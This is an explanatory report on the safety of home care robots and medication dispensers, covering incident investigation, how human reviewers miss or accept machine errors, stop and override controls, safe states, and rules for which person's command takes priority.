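If Mrs Dahl fell tomorrow and her robot called nobody, her daughter might not know whom to ask for an investigation. In 2020, Winfield and colleagues found no British equivalent of the Air Accidents Investigation Branch for robots like hers. In a care home, staff could report an accident to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, or to the Health and Safety Executive, which covers workplaces. The researchers doubted that either had the expertise to investigate a robot. In settings that neither body covers, they thought people could only contact the manufacturer, which might have no process for investigating accidents.

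They proposed a team with an independent lead investigator, independent experts on robots and on how people interact with them, a manager from the place where the accident happened and an engineer from the manufacturer. A team of that size can't investigate every jammed sachet, so a home care service would have to investigate most near misses itself, as airlines do, and call in a full team for serious harm.

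A service that wanted to learn from incidents elsewhere would find few reports. The FDA's Total Product Life Cycle (*TPLC*) database collects the reports that the American regulator has received about each type of device. It lists one report for remote medication management systems, which are dispensers that a professional schedules from a distance. That report, from 2024, records no symptoms in the patient.

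One report is poor evidence that these machines rarely fail. When dispensers failed in the Espoo homes, somebody brought the medicines within two hours, so failures like these might never be reported. American rules require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again, which leaves out many smaller faults. Somebody also has to notice the problem and connect it with the machine. If Mrs Dahl has a stroke after several missed doses, the hospital may record the stroke without learning about the dispenser.

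The listing doesn't give the number of dispensers in use, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. It also leaves out reminder robots sold as consumer products.

Winfield and colleagues cite a study that found 10,624 FDA reports about robotic surgery between 2000 and 2013, including 8,061 device malfunctions, during more than 1.75 million procedures. Surgery is riskier than a home care robot releasing a sachet, but several professionals are also in the room when a surgical robot fails. The English health service receives more than two million reports of safety incidents a year, and only about 50,000 involve moderate harm or worse. Staff can learn from the rest before somebody suffers serious harm, so a rise in reports of minor faults in home care robots would probably be a good sign.

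### Two objections

Recording does not help a patient who has just fallen. Supporters can answer that an investigation protects other patients, and Mrs Dahl too if she comes home from hospital to the same faulty robot. But the camera would record her at home largely for other people's benefit, so she should be free to refuse the images while still allowing records of doses and motor movements.

Researchers can also learn from staged accidents, before anyone is hurt. After the staged exoskeleton accident, the investigators recommended a fail-safe to stop the frame from freezing under load when it loses power, and an alarm for failed muscle sensors. Manufacturers of home care robots could stage power cuts, lost connections and silent falls before they sell a machine. A recorder would still not replace the on-call nurse, because Mrs Dahl would need help long before an investigation was finished.

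The second objection is that the manufacturer may be the only one who can interpret the record. Under the draft standard, it can use its own codes, add its own fields and leave the reasons blank. Investigators of fatal crashes involving automated cars have needed manufacturers' help to get data from proprietary recorders. A manufacturer knows its robot best, but it has an interest in blaming something other than the robot, such as the patient's climb onto a chair or the cleaner's disinfectant.

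Putting an independent investigator in charge helps only if independent experts can read the log without help from the manufacturer's engineer. To make that possible, the manufacturer could give a regulator its list of codes and the software for reading the log before it sells the robot. Mrs Dahl can't negotiate this for a single dispenser, but a public care authority that orders several hundred can refuse to buy a machine whose log only the manufacturer can read.

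## Whether human reviewers catch a robot's mistakes

A recorder helps only after an incident, so Mrs Dahl's safety on a given evening depends on somebody noticing that something is wrong. In trials, clinicians have often failed to notice mistakes, especially when a machine had already given them an answer. But supporters of prior approval and of supervision by exception both assume that a person who looks will notice.

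A reviewer can accept a robot's wrong recommendation or miss a problem the robot didn't flag. Suppose a later model of dispenser misreads Mrs Dahl's blood oxygen from a badly lit video and recommends withholding her blood thinner. A nurse who agrees without ringing Mrs Dahl makes what *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls a commission error, accepting a wrong action. On another evening, Mrs Dahl has hit her head but collects her sachet as usual, so no alarm goes out. A nurse who sees a clear screen and moves on to the next patient makes an omission error, meaning she fails to act because nothing prompted her. With no recommendation to doubt, she has no reason to open the record.

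Both errors predate today's AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people in aviation and in monitoring jobs have followed wrong advice from simpler automated systems and missed problems that those systems failed to flag.

### Accepting a wrong recommendation

Morey, Rayo and Woods ran the trial closest to a home care nurse's work, reported in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025). They showed 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses the records of 10 past patients, as if the participants were monitoring them remotely, and asked how worried they were about each one. In some cases, software added the percentage chance of an emergency. Participants did well if they worried more about the patients heading for an emergency than about the others.

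*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. A drop of 100 per cent means, roughly, that participants could no longer tell the two groups of patients apart. Participants without AI had easily handled some of the cases in which the predictions were misleading.

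Training in AI doesn't reliably stop reviewers from accepting its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70 per cent consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors who received sound suggestions scored 84.9 per cent on average, compared with 73.3 per cent for those whose suggestions contained planted errors in three of the six cases.

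The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which found the largest drops in accuracy. Twenty-seven radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

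In that study, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. No home care service would keep a machine that was wrong so often, so the overall harm in ordinary use should be much smaller. The software in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Readers gave the same wrong answer in 93 of those 120, but this isn't evidence of heavy deference, because in 81 of the 93 they had also been wrong without AI. In the other 12, the software led them from a right answer to its own wrong one, while 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right.

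Doctors and AI can make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared 13 family doctors' diagnoses with an AI's suggestions in 260 simulated consultations in Spain. The doctors could see the suggestions in only some of the consultations. When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it 56 per cent of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion and 39 per cent if not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the AI improved the doctors' accuracy, although one of the researchers works for the company that makes it.

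AI support can cause more mistakes than it corrects. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) made 560 assessments with AI support. In 67 of them, they changed their answer to agree with the software about which side of a cut-off it fell on. The change corrected a mistake in 29 assessments and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38.

People can also defer to each other. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of making a correct final decision if that opinion came from AI rather than a colleague. Having a second nurse check the first nurse's approval may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it appears.

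Reviewers seem less prone to automation bias when they have a stake in the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who knew little about what they were judging, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did a task from their own job, researchers found much weaker evidence of bias or none. This is encouraging for a nurse who checks her own patients, though the radiologists were also experts.

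### Missing a problem when the machine is silent

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested whether software can avoid misleading people by giving no prediction when it is likely to be wrong. They gave 259 hospital clinicians nine written cases to treat, based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. The clinicians worked through the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw every prediction, including the wrong ones. When a prediction was likely to mislead, the remaining 134 instead saw a message that the model was deferring to them.

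The table covers the conditions where the software's prediction was wrong, plus a few correct predictions that the researchers withheld to make the test more realistic.

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Misleading prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment, but the clinician gave none | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needed no treatment, but the clinician gave it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

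Withholding the misleading predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to the level seen without AI, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they had without it. Some seem to have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though all 134 had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Everyone did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may explain a little of the change.

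The risk is probably greater in home care. These clinicians knew the software had given no opinion, and they still had to decide how to treat the patient. When Mrs Dahl's dispenser raises no alarm, nobody tells the nurse that its sensors can't detect a head injury, and the nurse doesn't have to make any decision about Mrs Dahl that day.

*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* reports that when the software missed an abnormality in a scan, readers also missed it in 70 per cent of cases. Some readers would have missed it without the software too, so we can't tell how many of these misses the software caused.

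*MDEF-AI* proposes the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient is safe. It argues that this becomes more dangerous as people trust a system more, because the lack of alerts then reassures them more. The paper doesn't test this claim, but it is plausible. A nurse who has seen a dispenser work properly for 300 days has good reason to trust it, and will probably be slow to suspect a fault if one occurs.

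People also get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they began to miss more of them after about half an hour. A home care nurse's work is more varied, but she may go weeks without seeing an alarm that matters.

### Nine real alarms among fifty-nine

Suppose a service monitors 1,000 patients and 10 of them have a real problem on a given day. Its alarm detects 90 per cent of real problems and wrongly goes off for 5 per cent of the other 990 patients. That produces 9 real alarms and about 50 false ones, so about 15 per cent of alarms are real. A nurse who assumed every alarm was false would be right about 85 per cent of the time.

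At ten minutes each, 59 alarms would take her nearly ten hours. If she has only two hours, she will have to skim. She might glance at each record, see that the patient collected her last sachet and close the alarm. The table is based on the assumption that she recognises two real alarms in three when she skims. It also includes a less sensitive alarm, which catches 70 per cent of real problems but wrongly goes off for only 1 per cent of other patients.

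| Arrangement | Alarms | Real alarms | Patients in trouble whom the nurse finds | Patients in trouble whom nobody finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive alarm, nurse checks each one properly | 59 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Sensitive alarm, nurse skims | 59 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Less sensitive alarm, nurse checks each one properly | 17 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

With the less sensitive alarm, the nurse needs just under three hours and finds one more patient than she does by skimming. A service that tested the alarms without the nurse would choose the more sensitive one and might do worse.

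Prescribing software has for years given hospital doctors frequent alerts about problems such as interactions between medicines. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors in one Saudi hospital overrode 92 per cent of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. If the nurse dismissed alarms at that rate, she would follow up about 5 of her 59. Even if all 5 were real, she would have dismissed 4 of the 9 real ones.

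A doctor can override an alert and still act on it, though. In a third of the overrides, the doctor said she would monitor the patient as recommended, and in 27 per cent she said she would adjust the dose. Some doctors may have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest. The count doesn't show how many patients were then monitored, or how many overrides were mistakes.

Many alerts should be dismissed. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, the pharmaceutical review rated most alerts as correct in content but found that many were irrelevant to the particular patient. However, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians who get used to overriding false alerts may overlook true ones.

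Dismissal rates also vary widely. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* examined 46,212 medication alerts and found that doctors accepted between 71 and 78 per cent, depending on the type of visit. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined painkiller warnings based on the patient's genes. Clinicians overrode 37 per cent of these overall, 4 per cent in emergency care and 57 per cent in rheumatology. They overrode 60 per cent when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, possibly because they knew the patient had tolerated it. Clinicians may pay more attention to a warning specific to the patient than to a general one, but those who know the patient's history will sometimes have good reason to reject it.

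### How far this applies to a nurse or a relative

Nearly all of this evidence comes from hospitals or written cases. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Home-Care and Community Nursing*, a review, says the evidence for home care is limited and comes mostly from early studies. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found 13 reports on AI systems that act with some independence, only two of which evaluated nurses working with such a system in live care.

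A home care nurse can ring Mrs Dahl, ask about the headache and listen to how she answers, while the doctors in the trials worked from written cases and could not question the patient. Without a call, though, the nurse may have only a dose time and a missed-sachet symbol. If Mrs Dahl doesn't pick up, verifying the robot's output may take an hour's drive, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify.

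Less medical training seems to make people easier to mislead. In Jabbour and colleagues' respiratory study, misleading predictions reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers with false AI findings on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI but only 7 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without AI.

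Mrs Dahl's daughter has no medical training, but she has known her mother for decades. She may be better than any nurse at hearing when her mother is confused, but worse at judging whether a missed blood thinner can wait until morning. A service could ask her only about things she can judge, such as whether her mother sounds like herself, and leave decisions about medicine to the nurse.

The daughter also gets one patient's alarms instead of a thousand patients'. If Mrs Dahl's risk is average and each day is like the day in the example, her daughter would receive about 18 false alarms and 3 real ones in a year. That is manageable, but most of the calls that interrupt her at work would still be false alarms, and after ten of them she might wait until lunch to ring back.

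### What a visitor notices without looking for it

A nurse who brings a patient's tablets may also notice that the patient is holding on to the door frame, is wearing the same cardigan as last week or hasn't opened their post. These checks aren't in the care plan, and managers don't count them when they calculate how many visits a tablet dispenser could replace.

Visitors also find problems later when they come less often. In eastern Finland, medication visits were roughly seven days apart once patients had dispensers. At that interval, a bruise that appears on a random day will be three and a half days old on average before anyone sees it. That could be far too late for a patient on a blood thinner who has hit her head.

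Hospital research suggests that nurses' observations are also useful to software. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN, a warning system that combines AI with nurses' skill at noticing when something is wrong. It shortened the average hospital stay by more than half a day and reduced the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by 7.5 per cent. A similar system for home care would have much less information to use if nurses had stopped visiting.

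A Japanese study of a single patient shows how a dispenser can replace both home visits and the reading of records. *Improved Medication Adherence of an Elderly Diabetic Patient at a Dwelling Home* (Suzuki, Takahashi and Tofukuji, 2024) followed a 71-year-old woman with diabetes for about six months. Before she had the dispenser, a pharmacist visited every week to fill a medication calendar and check for leftover tablets, but the woman still forgot her tablets once or twice after dinner at weekends. The dispenser played music when a dose was due. If she hadn't taken it after 30 minutes, the dispenser rang her two daughters and the pharmacist in turn.

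The researchers also linked the dispenser to an electronic record that the pharmacist and family could read, but the pharmacist and family hardly used it. The dispenser rang the pharmacist and the daughter about missed doses, so neither had to check the record, and the pharmacist no longer had to look for leftover tablets. Relying on the calls was sensible as long as a missed dose was the only thing that could go wrong.

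On 14 August at 18:30, the dispenser rang all three contacts, but none could answer immediately. The elder daughter then phoned her mother and got no reply. A home care nurse went in with a spare key and found the house empty. Neighbours eventually told the daughter that her mother had fallen ill in a supermarket and gone to hospital by ambulance. The alarm prompted the family to look for her, but only because she had fallen ill before her evening dose. If she had collapsed at home an hour after taking it, the dispenser would not have rung anyone until the next morning.

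The study also includes problems that a missed-dose alarm does not cover. Three times, the patient opened the machine to get her tablets and they fell inside. Her long-term blood sugar, which the researchers had hoped would improve, did not change, and only a blood test could show that. The record would also have been hard to skim. It used the same cross for a forgotten dose and for the midday slot, when she had no medicine due, so anyone who read it daily would have learned to ignore crosses.

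A study of one patient can't establish what usually happens, and the researchers had helped develop an earlier version of the dispenser. The pharmacist was also unusually well informed because he often exchanged messages with the family and the visiting nurses. Ignoring the record would be much riskier for a pharmacist without those contacts.

### Which remedies people have tried

The most obvious remedy is to show the reviewer the evidence behind a recommendation. In the nursing trial, some participants saw the patient's data with the relevant parts marked, alongside the software's prediction. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), these markings had very little effect because the prediction, a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else. Similarly, in an earlier trial by Jabbour's group, visual explanations did not remove the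 harm from biased advice, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

A warning about the advice itself has worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases with ChatGPT's suggestions, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT generally is and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion's reliability from three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

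For Mrs Dahl, the equivalent might be a bed sensor that shows whether its reading agrees with the microphone's about a fall. Both sensors can still be wrong at once, and a green light on a wrong recommendation could make the nurse even less careful. A traffic light also can't help when the machine makes no recommendation. The screen could at least show what the machine can't detect and when it last received a reading.

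Hospital evidence gives some support for ranking alarms. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes software with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 97 per cent of the prescriptions they concerned, warnings 54 per cent and reminders 1 per cent. This difference may be partly due to the design, because doctors can't easily click past a mandatory alert, whether or not they have read it. Home care services could reserve the top level for a few events, such as a missed dose of blood thinner, and stop sending alerts that staff almost never act on.

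So far, mainly researchers have used planted errors to test reviewers, but airports also use them in daily work, by inserting false images of weapons into luggage scans. A home care service could add to the nurse's list an invented patient who has reported a fall but set off no alarm, then check whether anyone rings the patient. A small test would give only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch errors. If they caught 14 of 20, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent. Planted cases would also take time from real patients, and the trials that used them did not test whether planting them regularly makes reviewers more alert.

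Phoning a random sample of patients who set off no alarm could find problems the alarm misses. In the invented service, 941 patients set off no alarm and 1 of them is in trouble. If a nurse rang 20 of the 941 at random, she would have only a 2 per cent chance of reaching that patient. Over a year of such days, her 7,300 calls would find about eight people in trouble whom the alarm had missed, provided she recognised the problem on the phone. The service could then estimate how often patients who set off no alarm were in trouble, which it can't do from its alarm log. The calls would take more than three hours a day and do little for any one patient.

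Limiting the number of patients per reviewer would leave more time for each alarm, but the evidence that more time prevents deference is weak. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists gave up a right answer for a wrong one at a rate of about 7 per cent with or without time pressure, although time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The study had few such cases, and its time limits applied to single assessments. A nurse with 59 alarms in a two-hour slot may leave some unopened, and limiting her number of patients would prevent that whether or not it made her more sceptical.

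Of these remedies, only scheduled visits put someone in the room on a day when no alarm has gone off. How often to visit is unclear, because the Finnish study of visits did not measure what staff would have found on the visits they stopped making. A service that introduces dispensers to several hundred patients could find out by randomly assigning the patients to weekly or fortnightly visits. After six months, a nurse who didn't know which group each patient was in could examine everyone and count the unreported injuries, side effects and cases of weight loss.

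## How people stop, correct or take over from the robot

A nurse who notices a mistake may have 20 minutes to stop it before a patient's next dose, and the dispenser may have lost its connection. A legal right to intervene helps only if the control works at that moment and she can tell that it has worked.

### Seven kinds of override

A veto delay is a pause between a robot announcing an action and carrying it out, which gives people a chance to object if the robot has made a wrong inference. Suppose Mrs Dahl's companion robot detects a crash and infers that she has fallen. It announces that it will ring her daughter in 30 seconds unless she says no. She can cancel the call if she has only dropped a pan, but it goes ahead if she is unconscious. The delay works here because the robot should call if she doesn't answer. A veto delay would be a poor way to decide whether to withhold her blood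 thinner, because she could miss a dose just by being in the bath when the robot made its announcement.

A hold pauses one task and leaves the others running. Without it, a patient who doesn't want a reminder to wash while a friend is visiting may unplug the robot, which would also switch off its fall detection. A hold should end at a set time, because people forget to lift it. A hold on a medicine should alert a nurse immediately.

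A stop control needs to be within the patient's reach. Somebody on the floor in front of the robot may see the danger but can't get to a button on its back. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues favour short spoken commands such as "stop", and a few simple gestures such as an open hand. They suggest that in cluttered rooms the robot accept a gesture only after the person has held it for about a second, to avoid false positives. A robot moving at half a metre per second would travel 50 centimetres in that time. Gestures are therefore better for sending a robot away than for stopping it in an emergency, when the patient would need a wearable button and a robot that backs off when it touches something unexpected.

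Manual access lets a patient get her tablets if a power cut outlasts the dispenser's battery. MedMinder, an American dispenser company, says its battery lasts about 6 to 12 hours. If the power failed at 21:00, the battery would have to last 11 hours to release Mrs Dahl's 08:00 dose. Prompts may also be shorter on battery power. The MedSmart dispenser, sold by e-pill, sounds its alarm indefinitely on its docking station but for only 90 minutes on battery.

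Once the battery is flat, somebody needs a key to open the dispenser. Hero's has one in a compartment on its back (*How do I access pills if I lose power?*), while e-pill supplies one key for the caregiver and one as a backup. If a key is kept on the machine, Mrs Dahl can open it immediately, but she could also open it one evening when confused and take the next day's tablets. If her daughter has both keys in another town, nobody can open it in time. A neighbour could keep one, or it could be kept in a key safe and the nurse could give out the code by phone. Unless the tablets are in labelled sachets, whoever opens the machine also needs a printed medication list, because the screen may be dark.

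Remote takeover helps when the resident is alone and the robot can't finish a task, for example because it is stuck between a chair and the door. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a person may have information or abilities that the robot's recovery software lacks.

Staff can undo a mistaken change by returning to an earlier care plan. If a nurse types 18:00 instead of 08:00 on Monday, a colleague can restore Friday's plan on Tuesday. But Friday's plan may include a medicine that the doctor stopped over the weekend, so the software should list every difference between the two plans, and a professional should approve each one. Restoring the plan doesn't reverse the effects of a sachet Mrs Dahl has already taken.

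When nobody answers, the robot follows a preset default. MedReady (2019) describes a dispenser whose tray turns at the next alarm, moving the missed dose out of reach. The nurse's screen should show the default the doctor has chosen for each medicine, so that she knows what will happen if she does nothing.

### Why stopping can hurt the patient

A dispenser that stops may withhold a dose the patient needs. A robot arm helping Mrs Dahl out of a chair may drop her if its motors lose power, or trap her against the chair if its joints lock. A wheeled robot that halts in a doorway can block her walking frame or a paramedic.

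Machine safety rules developed around equipment that becomes harmless without power. In a Category 0 stop, the machine loses power immediately. In Category 1, it comes to a controlled halt and then loses power, and in Category 2 the power stays on after the halt. According to *Physical AI*, the electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 generally requires Category 0 or 1 for an emergency stop. It allows exceptions where keeping the power on prevents further hazards and the machine monitors its own standstill. A robot holding up a patient would need such an exception.

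A robot that walks on two legs has the same problem even when it isn't touching anyone, because it falls over without power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Siemens engineers to fit a Unitree G1 humanoid with a factory-grade stop system. The robot moved small cubes around a 3 by 1.5 metre work area. If someone crossed a curtain of light beams or pressed the emergency button, a safety controller sent a stop command by radio.

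Established methods can assess everything until the stop command leaves the controller. The robot then has to halt and keep its balance, which depends on its own control software and on a computer with no safety rating. The engineers therefore do not claim that the whole system is certified. A home care robot also has to work next to the patient, so a light curtain cannot keep people away from it as it can in a factory.

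Whether a humanoid can stop safely also depends on what it is doing when somebody presses the button. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) define a state as stoppable if the robot's emergency routine is likely enough to bring it to a stable stance within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint moving too far. They simulated the routine from many moments in a task and trained a neural network, the monitor, to predict the chance of success. If the prediction drops below a chosen threshold, the robot starts the routine itself, before it reaches a position where it can no longer stop safely. They also ran the monitor on a real G1.

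The method covers one known task in a known environment, and home care meets neither condition. The robot also ends up standing with both feet on the ground and both arms raised alongside its body. That may suit a robot working alone, but one holding Mrs Dahl by the elbow would have to let go of her or pull her arm up. A care robot's definition of a safe stop would have to include what happens to the person it is holding.

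### Safe states and the ISO standard

A safe state is the condition a robot goes into when it stops or fails, chosen so that stopping doesn't harm the patient. The international safety standard for these machines is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It focuses on three types: mobile servant robots, which do jobs such as fetching a cup; physical assistant robots, which support or strengthen a person's movements; and person carriers.

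The 2014 edition was still current in June 2026. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was then a final draft awaiting approval. An earlier draft, which ISO (2024) circulated for comment, drops the clauses on person carriers, sets no requirements for transporting people and excludes robots that are medical devices. A manufacturer would therefore find little in it about a machine that carries Mrs Dahl from her bed to a chair. In the United States, the FDA's guidance is more useful for her dispenser.

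The table suggests a safe state for each type. The entries apply the definition above to home care and are not ISO's wording.

| Type of robot | Safe state | What a person must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine dispenser | Follows the doctor's default for the dose that is due, keeps later doses locked and alerts a nurse | Ring the patient, and bring any dose she needs |
| Companion robot without an arm | Stops talking and moving, but can still call for help | Find out why she stopped it |
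| Mobile servant robot | Halts clear of the patient and the doorway, with a secure grip on anything it is holding | Take the object and push the robot aside if necessary |
| Physical assistant robot | Keeps bearing her weight, adds no force and lowers her slowly if it can | Help her to a stable seat before releasing her |
| Person carrier | Brakes on level ground and keeps her upright | Help her off |
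| Walking humanoid | Moves its hands away from her, unless she is leaning on it, and stands balanced or sits down | Switch it off once it can't fall on her |

Several of these states need power, so the robot needs enough battery in reserve to reach them. Mrs Dahl's physical assistant robot should not start lifting her unless it has enough charge to put her down again.

A robot that has reached a safe state may not be able to carry on with its task. *Physical AI* treats removing the immediate hazard, restoring the conditions for the task and resuming the task as separate steps. A servant robot that has stopped with a full cup may be safe, but if Mrs Dahl has moved to the sofa, the robot has to find her again before it goes on.

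Some walking robots will arrive before the standards for them. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that ISO plans to publish a standard in about May 2028 for robots that need active control to stay upright. It is for industrial robots, and the committee is setting its scope to avoid overlap with ISO 13482. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer addressed standards.

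### A blood thinner stopped at 07:40

Suppose a blood test shows that Mrs Dahl's kidneys are no longer clearing her blood thinner properly. At 07:40 her doctor stops the medicine with immediate effect. The 08:00 sachet contains the blood thinner and two other tablets she still needs. The dispenser lost its connection at 07:05, so the change can't reach it.

Under the first design, the dispenser follows the schedule in its own memory. This is usually sensible, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that core functions keep working without a network. But here the dispenser will prompt Mrs Dahl at 08:00 and release the sachet when she presses the button. The nurse's screen should warn her that the change has not arrived, and show when the dispenser last connected and what it will do at 08:00. At 07:43 the nurse rings Mrs Dahl and asks her not to press the button. If Mrs Dahl forgets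 the call when the music starts, she will take the blood thinner.

Under the second design, the dispenser needs fresh permission from the central system before each release. The system would normally send it at 07:55, but after the doctor's order it sends none, and the sachet stays locked. The nurse can be confident that the sachet is locked without any message from the dispenser, as long as no earlier permission is still valid. If the system had sent a whole day's permissions at midnight, the dispenser would still release the sachet.

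The drawback is that every lost connection also blocks doses that patients need. If 1,000 patients each took two doses a day and their dispensers were offline 1 per cent of the time, the service would block about 20 doses a day, or 7,300 a year. If doctors urgently stopped a medicine 24 times a year, an outage would coincide with one of those orders about once every four years. The service would therefore block about 30,000 doses for each wrong release it prevented. Staff could bring many of those doses by hand, but that would take up much of the time the dispensers were supposed to save.

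The third design keeps the local schedule but adds a hold that works without a connection. When the dispenser doesn't confirm the change within two minutes, the central system alerts the nurse. She rings Mrs Dahl and asks her to press the hold button. The dispenser locks the 08:00 sachet and displays a short code, which Mrs Dahl reads out. The code is different for each machine and dose, so the central system can use it to confirm that the right sachet is locked. A practical nurse then brings the other two tablets and takes away the old roll.

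| Design | What happens at 08:00 | What the nurse needs to have confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Stored schedule | The dispenser releases the sachet if Mrs Dahl presses the button | That the change has not arrived, and that Mrs Dahl or someone with her has agreed to leave the sachet |
| Fresh permission for each dose | The sachet stays locked | That no valid permission exists, and that somebody is bringing the other tablets |
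| Stored schedule with a local hold | The sachet stays locked if Mrs Dahl sets the hold | That the code matches this machine and the 08:00 dose, and that somebody is bringing the other tablets |

In all three, the screen must show separately whether the doctor has ordered the change, the system has sent it, the dispenser has received it and the dispenser has applied it to the 08:00 dose. A single green tick marked "plan updated" could mean any of these. If the nurse sees that tick at 07:41 and moves on to another patient, nobody will ring Mrs Dahl, even if the dispenser has not applied the change.

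The third design is probably best for most patients, but it fails if Mrs Dahl doesn't answer the phone or can't follow the instructions. Somebody then has to reach her within 20 minutes. For a patient who often can't answer, the pharmacy could pack the blood thinner in its own sachet, and the service could require fresh permission only for that sachet. A lost connection would then block one medicine instead of all of them. A second connection would make lost connections rarer. MedMinder's dispenser, for example, has a mobile connection and can also use WiFi.

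After 08:00, the nurse still has to deal with the 20:00 sachet and the rest of the roll, which may contain the blood thinner too. When the dispenser reconnects, it should load the newest plan before it releases anything else and report what it did that morning. If Mrs Dahl has taken the tablet after all, the nurse needs to tell the doctor straight away.

### Whose command wins

Conflicting commands are likely when four people can control the same machine. ISO's 2024 draft has a clause on using several command devices with one robot, but a machine standard is unlikely to decide whether a daughter outranks a nurse. The home care service should agree on that with Mrs Dahl and write it into her care plan. A workable rule has five parts:

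1. Anyone can stop the robot from moving, and a stop beats any command to move.
2. Only somebody who can see Mrs Dahl can restart it, and only with her agreement.
3. If Mrs Dahl refuses to let the robot touch, approach or film her, her refusal beats everyone else's wishes, provided that she has the capacity to make that decision.
4. The robot releases medicines only under the current plan from her doctor or nurse. Mrs Dahl can refuse a dose, and her daughter can pause one briefly while the dispenser calls a nurse, but neither can add a dose.
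5. The remote operator can steer the robot only within the limits that the others have set.

A stop takes priority because an unnecessary one usually wastes only a few minutes, while ignoring a necessary one could break Mrs Dahl's wrist. Stopping means going into the safe state, so an arm bearing her weight keeps holding her. Restarting needs more care than stopping. In the Siemens work area, nobody can restart the robot until the intruder has left and an operator has acknowledged the stop, but in a home the person in the way may be Mrs Dahl herself.

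Medicines need a different rule because neither releasing nor withholding a dose is always the cautious choice. Unlike the doctor and nurse, the daughter usually doesn't know what a missed dose would do, so her pause should last perhaps 15 minutes before the doctor's default applies. Without that limit, a relative could withhold treatment for days by pressing the same button. The remote operator ranks last because she knows least about Mrs Dahl and may be working for the manufacturer.

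Suppose an operator is steering a robot towards Mrs Dahl with a cup of tea, and Mrs Dahl tells it to stop. Her daughter, watching on an app, presses "continue" because her mother has drunk nothing since breakfast. The care plan also calls for a drink at 15:00. Under this rule, the robot stays where it is. The daughter or the nurse can ring Mrs Dahl and try to persuade her.

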